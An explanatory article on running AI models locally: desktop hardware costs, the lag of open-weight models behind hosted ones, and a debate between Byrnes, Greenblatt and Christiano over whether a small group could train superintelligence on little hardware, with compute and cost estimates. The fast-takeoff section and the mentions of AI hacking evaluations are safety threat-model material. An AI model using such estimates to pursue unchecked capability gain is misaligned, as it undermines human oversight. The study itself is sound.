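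Most of these computers use no more power than a household appliance. ServeTheHome, a review site, measured a peak of 198 watts for the 192-gigabyte GMKtec, according to Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026). The computer used less than half of full power when running language models, probably because the processor spent much of its time waiting for memory. Geerling, in *Dell's version of the DGX Spark fixes pain points*, found that the Dell's central processor peaked at around 140 watts, which left another 140 for the graphics processor and everything else. The previous Mac Studio used a maximum of 480 watts, and Lawton found that the M5 Ultra used only slightly more power than its predecessor.

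### The price of memory

A shortage of memory chips, caused partly by data centres buying so many of them, has made local AI much more expensive. The price of GMKtec's 128-gigabyte machine has risen by 75 per cent from $1,999. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* calculates that Apple's largest memory upgrade, at $15,500, costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as the same upgrade did in 2025. 9to5Mac reported that Apple had earlier stopped offering more than 96 gigabytes in the previous model because of the shortage.

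Going from 256 to 512 gigabytes of memory adds $11,500 to the price of a Mac Studio, which is more than a second 256-gigabyte machine costs. *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the choice buyers face. Two machines have twice the processors, but they have to exchange data over a cable when they run one model together.

Buyers may also have to wait. In November, Apple was quoting a wait of 13 to 15 weeks for a Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra. Nvidia responded to the shortage with a DGX Spark that has only 64 gigabytes of memory. StorageReview found that Dell's 64-gigabyte version kept up with the 128-gigabyte one until it ran out of usable memory, at 58.8 gigabytes. The cheaper version is enough for a model the size of Qwen 3.8 27B.

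### A trillion parameters

At four bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. In theory this fits in the largest Mac Studio, with 12 gigabytes to spare. At a more realistic 4.5 bits, the model needs 562 gigabytes and doesn't fit. The owner would have to round the parameters to fewer bits or connect several machines.

A trillion-parameter model is practical on a desk only if it is a mixture of experts, which uses a fraction of its parameters for each token. If the model were dense, an M5 Ultra could write at most 2.4 tokens a second even with the whole model in memory, because it would have to read 500 gigabytes for every token. With a mixture of experts that used 40 billion parameters at a time, the machine would read 20 gigabytes per token and could write at most 60 tokens a second.

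Nvidia announced the DGX Station for Windows in October, for sale by the end of the year. Sina's *英伟达发布DGX Station for Windows* (2026) reports that the machine supports models of up to about a trillion parameters, draws up to 1,600 watts and needs a 20-amp circuit. At that peak, it uses 80 times as much power as a human brain. Other companies already sell machines with the same GB300 chip and 748 gigabytes of memory, including the Supermicro model in TechRadar's *Supermicro just launched a $93,000 AI desktop* and the HP model in TechRadar's *A new $132,000 desktop workstation crams 748GB of memory and liquid cooling*.

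Of the 748 gigabytes, only 252 are fast memory attached to the graphics processor. The other 496 belong to the central processor. HardverFokusz.hu's *Érkezik a Windows-alapú NVIDIA DGX Station* (2026) gives the speed of the link between the two processors as 900 gigabytes a second, which is slower than the M5 Ultra's memory. About half of a 500-gigabyte model would have to be stored in the central processor's memory. If half of the 20 gigabytes needed for each token had to cross the link, the machine could write at most 90 tokens a second, however fast the rest of its memory was. Software can raise this limit by keeping the most frequently used experts in the fast memory.

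A cluster is cheaper. Four Mac Studios with 256 gigabytes of memory each would cost about $43,200 and have a total of 1,024 gigabytes. Apple says four linked machines can run a model up to three times as fast as one. NVIDIA has linked two DGX Sparks to run a 235-billion-parameter model, which needed more than 120 gigabytes, at 11.73 tokens a second. A cluster is still standalone, since the owner controls all of it, but it is harder to set up than one machine and has more parts that can fail.

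### Gaming PCs and phones

Consumer computers can be just as independent with smaller models. The RTX 5090 has very fast memory, but only 32 gigabytes. That is enough for Qwen 3.8 27B, stored at four bits per parameter, and its full context of 262,144 tokens, but not for a 125-billion-parameter model. A PC can keep the rest of the larger model in its main memory, which is much slower.

A phone has far less memory. Suppose it has 12 gigabytes, can read 75 gigabytes a second and needs half its memory for other apps. An eight-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits per parameter would take up 4.5 gigabytes and write at most 17 tokens a second. Heat and limited battery life would make it hard to keep up that speed for an hour, let alone a month. For the office manager's job, a phone would be more useful for sending instructions to the machine on the desk.

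### Larger models in daily use

A model of 27 billion parameters leaves most of the memory in a 256-gigabyte Mac Studio unused. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio* therefore tested two larger open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. It concluded that the larger models need "recipes", or particular settings for the software that runs them, because the tools for Apple's chips are still maturing. Without those settings, a large model may run more slowly than the machine's memory bandwidth suggests.

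Running a model on a single machine can also work well. In *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026) describes testing Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next for four days on a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory. The model ran his personal assistants well enough that he made it their default, and it stayed fast through long sessions with many steps. He admits that hosted models are better and that the machine costs as much as several years of Anthropic's most expensive subscription.

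Viticci's assistants ran entirely on a local model. He also used local models for programming, but in some cases GPT-6 Astra directed them, and those jobs still needed a network connection, as Cadwell's agent in Arizona does.

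## How far do models you can own trail the best hosted ones?

Viticci made a local model the default for his assistants even though he thought hosted models were better. Researchers usually express that difference as a lag, the time it takes for a model that people can own to match the ability of a hosted system. The lag depends partly on the owner's machine, because the best open-weight models are far too large for a gaming PC. Someone with one graphics card is therefore further behind than someone with a cluster.

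### On one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag for models that fit on a single high-end gaming card. With four bits per parameter and room for 8,000 tokens of context, an RTX 4090 could hold a model of about 28 billion parameters, and the newer RTX 5090 about 40 billion. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open models within these limits and another to those of the best models of any kind, then measured the average time between the two lines.

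| Test | What it measures | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of many tests | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level multiple-choice questions in science | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 |

The index includes both exams, so its result isn't independent of theirs. LM Arena, the only measure based on users' preferences, showed the longest lag. But small models were catching up on that measure, gaining 125 points a year while the best models gained 80.

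An 8,000-token context would hold less than a tenth of the office's 200-page export rule. A longer context leaves less memory for the model, so the lag for office work was probably longer than these figures.

Scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow a rough update. The hosted version of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a February 2026 model small enough to run on an RTX 5090, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3, so by these scores the small model was at least ten months behind. The margins of error on the two scores overlap a great deal, so the true lag could be shorter.

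One forecast implies a much longer lag. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, an estimate he calls conservative. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was already several months behind the best hosted models. If Osman is right, the owner of one card will be nearly two years behind the best hosted models at that point.

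### Open models of any size

Epoch AI's main result in May 2026 was that the best open-weight models of any size trailed the best models in the world by an average of four months. For each day from the start of the year, it took the best open model available and measured the time since the best model in the world had last not been clearly better. In October 2025, it had found an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023.

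The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its data, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

The size of the gap also suggests a lag longer than four months. Open models were 8 points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the best models take about seven months to gain 8 points.

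When hosted models have just improved, a model you can own can also be only a few months behind but much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a hosted model only 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that same month, scored 60.

### Public and private tests

An analysis of 17 benchmarks, also from 2026, instead measured the time between a hosted model first passing a certain score on a test and an open model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several new scores in September 2024, and the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 matched them 4.3 months later. Repeating this for scores at regular intervals on each test gave about 110 measurements.

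Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the other eight, whose questions the testers keep private. The most likely reason for the difference is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests.

The figure from private tests could be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software faults can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some material from FrontierMath, one of those tests, which may have helped hosted models reach new scores early.

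Other researchers have measured the lag in particular skills. Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for hacking and for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

| Tests | Lag of the best open models (months) |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter definition |
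| Nine public benchmarks, 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Eight private benchmarks, 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| AISI's long simulated attack, July 2026 | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI's furniture test, September 2026 | About 7 |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The difference between AISI's two results matters for a month of office work. The short tasks each test a specific skill. The simulated attack has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old hosted model on the short tasks, but on the long attack it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI considers the attack result weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the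 next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

### Why the lag isn't longer

Distillation lets developers copy much of what a larger model can do. They give the larger model, called the teacher, many problems and save its answers, including the intermediate steps if they can see them. They then train a smaller model, the student, to predict those answers token by token. The student can learn a method from worked solutions without the long and expensive trial and error that went into training the teacher. Developers who have the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token it produced.

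The gains from distillation can be large. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. A DeepSeek model of the same size, released four months later, scored 62 per cent. It was built on Qwen and trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's much larger R1. By May 2025 a distilled model with only 8 billion parameters scored 61 per cent, one percentage point more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored seven months earlier.

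Distillation shortens the lag, but a developer who relies only on copying will always be behind, because somebody has to build the teacher model first. A student model may still beat its teacher on a narrow task after further training of its own.

Developers also train small models on far more text than they used to. According to Epoch AI, the amount of training data per active parameter in open models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. By August 2025, the ratio in recent models was 20 times that given by the 2022 "Chinchilla" formula for getting the best model from a fixed training budget. That formula leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. The developer pays for the extra training once, but a smaller model saves memory on every machine that runs it.

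Training has become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that better methods and data cut the cost of developing a model of a given quality to about a third each year. Training DeepSeek V3 took a tenth of the computing that Meta had used for Llama 3, then the next best open model.

Together these changes have let much smaller models match older large ones. Epoch AI puts the size of GPT-4, which needed a data centre, at about 1.8 trillion parameters. Google's Gemma 2, released a year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4, had 27 billion, about a sixty-seventh as many. It scored 36 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 31 for GPT-4, and did slightly better on LM Arena.

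Better chips have contributed less. The RTX 5090 has a third more memory than the RTX 4090, but a shortage of memory chips has since made large amounts of memory more expensive.

### The falling cost of a fixed score

The price of hosted answers is another measure of how quickly a given level of ability gets easier to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined test results with the lowest prices companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025. They found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

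They also estimated the causes. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year for all models and 4.6-fold for open ones. Since any company can sell access to an open model, its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They therefore attributed the difference, a factor of 1.15, to competition among the makers of closed models. Chips that deliver the same performance for 30 per cent less each year account for a factor of 1.43, which leaves about 3.2 for better algorithms:

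3.2 × 1.43 × 1.15 ≈ 5.3.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, September 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It uses five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. In the best-known example, answering a GPQA Diamond question with 75 per cent accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025. Under 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) calculates this as a 725-fold drop. That is more than 80-fold a year, so the example is far from typical of Roodman's data.

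Most of the difference between 13 and "five to ten" comes from what each study covered. Roodman included games, and his data run from 2023 into 2026, so they include earlier and later price cuts. A study with more high scores will also find a faster fall, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The two results aren't far apart given their uncertainty. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 12-fold annual fall, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 26.

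The price of using a model can fall faster than the size of the machine needed to run it. Competition lowers hosting companies' profits without making desktops more capable. A mixture-of-experts design cuts the cost of each token, but not the memory the owner needs.

Falling prices for hosted models also weaken one reason to buy a machine. Tabarrok points out that the leading companies keep cutting the price of a given level of ability while also improving their best models, so open models threaten them less than it seems. Open models are still often cheaper. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 at the developers' advertised prices.

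### Good scores on familiar tests

Small models' benchmark scores can overstate their ability. A developer with limited computing power attracts the most attention by using it to do well on popular benchmarks, and can create thousands of practice problems that closely resemble the test questions. Training on those problems will raise the model's score much more than it improves the model's office work.

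In Epoch AI's data, Hunyuan 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 61 per cent on the science exam GPQA Diamond in August 2025. That was slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best hosted models of the previous year. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, Hunyuan scored 52 per cent and Claude scored 77. The science exam alone would wrongly suggest that a model small enough to run on a phone could match Claude.

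Large open models have a milder form of the problem. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the firm's mix of tests. Its staff still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic's harness was better and partly because tests are an imperfect guide to real jobs.

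Companies that host models may also have an advantage that benchmarks don't measure. Their customers bring a huge variety of real problems and complain when the model fails. A developer that publishes its weights learns less about how people use them, because a copy on a disconnected machine sends no data back.

### What a small model can't remember

A small model has less room for facts, however well its developer trains it. In 2024 the researchers Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies and tested how much they could recall. The models stored at most about two bits of knowledge per parameter. For a model with 27 billion parameters, that gives

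27 × 10⁹ × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 6.8 gigabytes.

That is enough for about 20,000 books as compressed text, using the earlier estimate for the books Kim Peek memorised. It is more than almost anyone remembers, though less than the 10 gigabytes that Byrnes first allowed for everything a person knows. It is also an upper limit, because the models in the experiment reached it only for facts that appeared many times in training, and much of the content in a real model's training data appears only a few times. A trillion-parameter model could hold 37 times as much.

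The missing facts will mostly be obscure. A 27-billion-parameter model will have learned what an export licence is, but may not have learned which office in a small country issues one, or that a certain type of pump needs one. It may produce a plausible answer anyway.

The model can look up much of this, even without a network. A one-terabyte disk holds about 150 times as much as the model could memorise, so the engineering firm could load it with laws, product manuals and an encyclopaedia. The model would then only need to know enough to look in the right place and understand what it finds. Documents are also easier to update than parameters, and the owner can check them.

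A model still needs something to prompt it to search. If it has never learned that a certain type of pump tends to get stuck at customs, it has no cue to look that up. Someone also has to choose in advance which documents it can search.

### Tokens and time

Hosted systems often get better results by using more tokens. They write longer chains of reasoning, make several attempts or divide a job among many copies of the model. Gundlach and colleagues found that although the price of reaching any given score fell, the cost of running the best model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. When they held cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast.

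A single machine can't increase its spending in the same way. At 40 tokens a second, writing ten million tokens takes

10,000,000 ÷ 40 = 250,000 seconds,

or almost three days. That is a lot of text, but not an absurd amount for an agent. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens, including those it read, for one attempt at the simulated attack. Suppose an agent reads 90 million and writes 10 million. Even at the 2,500 tokens a second that a fast desktop can read, the reading would add ten hours.

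If the job divides neatly, a hosted service could spread the same work over 50 copies of the model and finish in less than two hours. The owner of one machine has to wait more than three days or accept a less thorough answer. So a local model that matched a hosted one token for token could still do worse on a job with a deadline.

This matters less for routine work. Once the owner has paid for the machine, extra tokens cost little more than the electricity used to generate them, so the machine can check invoices all night. Most of the office manager's tasks need thousands of tokens rather than millions. The export rule is a harder case because the truck is waiting, which limits how long the machine can work on it.

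### Will the gap widen?

SemiAnalysis argues that the gap opens and closes in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to make models more useful and pulls ahead. Other developers then work out what it did, partly through distillation, and catch up. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and use about four benchmarks for each, because tests from one era become too easy in the next.

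| Era | Hosted model that set the mark | Open model that passed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | More than a year |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | An updated DeepSeek R1 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

They conclude that the time needed to catch up has halved with each era. On this view, the next big advance will widen the gap again, but only briefly.

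Three eras are very little evidence for a trend, and the firm chose the models and the tests itself. Passing the first notable model of an era is also easier than keeping up with its successors. In the latest era, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first. The open models that caught up were also large, so the table doesn't show how quickly models that run on a gaming card catch up.

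Other measurements disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The 17-benchmark analysis found that it was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. But DeepSeek released R1 that month, when open developers had just copied the previous big advance, so a gap that shrinks and grows in cycles would produce the same pattern. AISI found that the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. It warned that open models may not repeat the jump that two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

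All these lags start at a model's release, which can be long after its training ends. GPT-4 was complete 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of up to 114 days for the model behind Claude Fable 5. Companies can use their newest models during that time, so people who own their AI are further behind the companies than behind the companies' customers.

The next big advance could be continual learning, which matters more for the office manager's job than slightly higher scores on a science exam. Hosted systems would probably have it first. If it were a better training algorithm, open developers could copy it within months, as they did with reasoning. Copying it would be much harder if it depended on what a hosted model had learned by working for millions of customers, because a rival can't reproduce that experience from a published paper.

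## Could a small group build one with little hardware?

A small group can already train a language model from scratch, but not a very good one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's training program, which takes three hours and costs $73 to run on eight H100s (Nvidia's data-centre chips). The model it produces matches OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests.

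Better models cost far more to train. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. At nanochat's price of about $3 an hour, that run would cost $94 million. Llama 3.1 was still well short of human-level reasoning.

Adapting a large company's model is much cheaper than training a new one. But to create their own human-level system, ten people without a data centre would need a far more efficient training method. Byrnes thinks such a method exists, because every human brain uses it.

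### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes made the case in *Foom & Doom 1*, starting with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which begins in a random state and learns to see, talk and plan from experience. The design can't be very complicated, because it has to fit in the genome. The design also needed no changes when people took up farming, science and rocketry.

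He then claims that this algorithm differs from a large language model and is more powerful. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating text, whereas a person who hears a puzzling remark is more likely to say "huh?" and try to make sense of it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will even invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. Byrnes expects imitation to bring a model quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but to help much less after that.

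A machine with the brain's algorithm would need no special preparation for a new job. A person learning to steer a remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without a research project first. The machine in the engineering office would likewise pick up export law as a new employee does.

Byrnes thinks the gaming card that could run such a system could also train it from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022.

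His boldest claim is that very little work separates the first impressive results from superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He guesses it would take 0 to 30 person-years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit for this stage. At the low end, a single training run might produce the first impressive results and superintelligence in the same week. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence after millions of person-years of research.

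He expects the last stretch to be short because a system that can't copy human understanding has to build its own. That makes human level hard to reach, but whatever got the system that far should take it further with more training. Its developers could also run it faster, enlarge it and make copies that share what they learn. Unlike Yudkowsky's scenario, this one doesn't require the AI to redesign itself.

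Byrnes has not changed his mind after a year and a half of progress in language models. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) wrote on December 4, 2026 that the main danger he works on is the same as in 2019. His list of reasons, which he introduced as "copied from last year, with minor updates", still describes the cortex's algorithm as more powerful than language models.

### Is there a simple algorithm to find?

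Some people doubt that the cortex contains an important secret. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* cited Beren Millidge, who has worked on both brains and machine learning, as writing that today's models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also pointed to newer designs such as Mamba and RWKV, which perform about as well as the transformer. If very different designs perform about equally well, most of the gains may come from scale. But these designs all learn from the same kind of text in much the same way, so they could also share a weakness that the brain doesn't have.

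Alternatively, the cortex may do roughly what a transformer does, and language models may lack a counterpart to the older structures beneath it, which help set goals and direct attention. Developers might then add the missing parts to an existing model. *My research agenda and work*, a 2026 post by another safety researcher, considers this the most likely route, with systems for continuous learning and managing long tasks built around a language model. It accepts that Byrnes's scenario could happen first. This route requires access to a strong model, which almost anyone can get through open-weight releases.

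Some neuroscientists doubt that the cortex can explain intelligence by itself. In *Beyond scaling*, Wack (2026) proposes that intelligence belongs to the whole brain, and that rodents, primates, humans and whales each have a different architecture for sending feedback through it. On this theory, going up a level requires reorganising the brain rather than adding more of the same tissue. Wack also argues that the brain's long-distance wiring grows faster than the brain itself, so each increase in size requires more resources than the last.

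This is a proposal rather than an established result, and Byrnes could still argue that the design of the whole brain must also fit in the genome. Wack's theory would do more to weaken the idea that developers could pass human level simply by adding neurons.

### Time and money

Byrnes takes his figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ operations, from Epoch AI. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²², and the training time is

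time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved).

An RTX 4090 gaming card peaks at about 1.65 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and an H100 at about 10¹⁵. Large training runs often achieve around 40 per cent of their hardware's peak.

| Hardware | At peak speed | At 40 per cent of peak |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 | 3.8 years | 9.6 years |
| Ten H100s | 23 days | 58 days |

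Byrnes says that training on a single card might take "many months", but that researchers would probably use something like ten H100s and finish in "maybe a couple weeks". Both times are too short for 2 × 10²² operations. At 40 per cent of peak, ten H100s would perform about a quarter of that many operations in two weeks, and one card would perform about a thirteenth in nine months. The estimates are rough guesses about an algorithm nobody has seen, so the mismatch isn't serious. But it does mean that "one gaming card" better describes the hardware that could run the finished system than the hardware anyone would want to use to train it.

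The cost is still low. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the run takes about 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost $42,000 at nanochat's price per chip-hour. The final training run for DeepSeek V3, a model known for its low training cost, took about 200 times as many hours on a similar chip. Finding the algorithm would also take many failed runs, but a hundred of them at full size would cost only $4.2 million.

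The estimate of the brain's own computing is much more uncertain, and its range is wide enough to support almost any conclusion about small groups. At Carlsmith's middle figure, a brain's first 20 years take 30 times as many operations as Byrnes allows. Ten H100s would need about five years to match that, and about 500 years at Carlsmith's high figure. Byrnes's own estimate for a well-understood algorithm is nearer 10¹² FLOP/s, and at that rate the same chips could finish in two days.

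A fast training run would also have to fit about 20 years of learning into a few weeks. Doing it in two weeks means learning about 520 times as fast as a person. Byrnes assumes a speed-up of at least 100, which alone would cut the time to about ten weeks. Part of the gain would come from having many copies learn from different experiences at once and then combining what they learned. That works well for language models, which can learn from millions of tokens in parallel. It might work less well for a system that learns like a person, because people have to learn some things in order, such as algebra before calculus.

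Computing power on this scale has become affordable only recently, so if the algorithm exists, many more people can now afford to look for it. A commenter on the essay estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later.

### Would weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply to Byrnes, in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He accepts that a much better algorithm could exist but expects people to find a poor version of it first. That version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime.

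By Byrnes's figures, training such a version would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as many as GPT-4 took. A basement group couldn't pay for that, but a large company could, and would have good reason to if the result was useful. Greenblatt therefore expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

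He also expects developers to combine the new method with language models. A language model might supply the general knowledge, for example, while the new part learned on the job. Customers would then see a product that got steadily better, and competitors would have time to respond.

Byrnes doubts that the two would work well together. He imagines a module in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation, which would probably get in the way of her own thinking. Predicting what Bob would say is useful to her, but Byrnes considers that a different skill. Greenblatt answers that people do learn by imitation, and that the algorithm in its natural form doesn't have to use human examples, as long as its developers can find some way to use them.

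The history of Go supports Greenblatt here, because the less elegant system, which began by imitating humans, was ready sooner. The original AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it improved by playing itself, and it beat one of the world's best players in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, came the following year.

Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new algorithm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that, on this analogy, language models would do a large share of human work before a new method overtook them over a year or two, using vast computing power. That scenario is very different from a small group building human-level AI with little hardware.

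They also disagree about what follows from a simple core. Greenblatt says that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developing it took many years of research. Another commenter argues that evolution proceeds in small steps that must each be useful, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of separate innovations. If there are 20 such innovations, a team that finds a few may have a slow or expensive general AI and years of work ahead.

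Someone else answered with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed it gradually from cruder machines, but a person who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in place. The analogy fits reverse-engineering a brain, but it is a poor description of ordinary AI research, in which developers try changes and keep whatever improves the results.

Byrnes can't think of a bottleneck that would let a system do impressive work but still delay superintelligence for years after the new method had proved useful. He adds that neuroscientists have published about 100,000 papers on the brain's details, which developers could use as soon as they understood the outline. Greenblatt answers that efficiency is the bottleneck, because an algorithm can work well and still need 1,000 times too much compute.

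Byrnes counts a new method as impressive only when it does something that existing systems can't. Language models have improved since that exchange, so a new method now has to be more capable to meet that standard, and would be closer to superintelligence when it does. This makes his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years easier to believe than it was in 2025, but partly because the rest of the field has also moved closer to superintelligence.

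Language models may also help with the search. Byrnes expected them to be research tools in the same class as search engines. His example of how long a simple idea can stay hidden was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that no one had solved despite a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians now have a proof, found with AI in November 2026. Anyone can rent such help, but the companies that make the best models can use far more of it, and sooner.

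### From skilled to superhuman

Greenblatt used AlphaZero, the program that followed AlphaGo Zero, to estimate the length of the last stretch. He measured skill in standard deviations. In a typical bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

He put a skilled Go player at 2 standard deviations above the median player, and strongly superhuman play at 7.5, which is 3 above the best human. He judged that ten times as much computing gains a program 2 to 4 standard deviations. The extra computing needed is then

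10^((7.5 − 2) ÷ gain per tenfold increase).

This gives a factor of 24 for a gain of 4 and about 560 for a gain of 2. Greenblatt's own rounded estimate is 30 to 300.

For Byrnes's hypothetical system, a factor of 30 to 300 would turn two months on ten H100s into 5 to 48 years on the same chips. A developer could instead finish in two months by renting 300 to 3,000 H100s, for $1.3 million to $13 million. A basement group couldn't afford that, but many start-ups could. So even if Greenblatt is right about AlphaZero, his estimate doesn't imply that only the largest companies could build superintelligence, and a brain in a box would only have to reach human level, which comes earlier.

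His forecast for real AI is more pessimistic. He expects each tenfold increase to yield a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations when systems are matching the best people. If that rate held throughout, the factor would be about 38,000 and the cost would be $1.6 billion.

A single training run can make progress through the range of human skill look quicker than it is. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, one version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to slightly better than the best, while the total computing it had used less than tripled. But the final version, a larger network that trained for much longer, seems to have needed more computing to reach the same two levels. Chess and Go programs in general took many years to pass through the human range.

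### Gradual doesn't mean slow

Greenblatt's reply builds on older arguments by Paul Christiano, whose best-known prediction is that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be obvious to everyone.

His reasoning is partly economic. When an improvement is cheap and very profitable, somebody has usually made it already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. These aren't close parallels, because few people were trying to put wheels on suitcases, whereas companies spend billions of dollars on better learning algorithms. Byrnes's better evidence is the brain, which learns in a way that no one has reproduced despite decades of well-funded work.

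Christiano would also expect the advantages of software to show up early. A company can run a mediocre system very fast, or in a million copies, and get useful work from it long before any single copy thinks as well as a person. Companies already do this with today's language models.

A simple formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence helps to separate the positions:

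rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance keeps rising, but automated researchers increase optimisation power even faster, and the step from fully automated programming to superintelligence takes about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that real progress on measurable predictions was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75 per cent. Byrnes expects a fast takeoff without a large increase in optimisation power, because he thinks the new kind of AI will be easy to improve.

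Gradual change could also happen quickly. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #195* that Christiano had gone on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast to warn about superintelligent AI researchers, which might arrive within a year. Christiano and Byrnes disagree about whether people would see such AI coming. Christiano expects large companies to get there through a series of valuable products, while Byrnes thinks a handful of people could do it with a method that everyone else is ignoring.

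### Where language models got their efficiency

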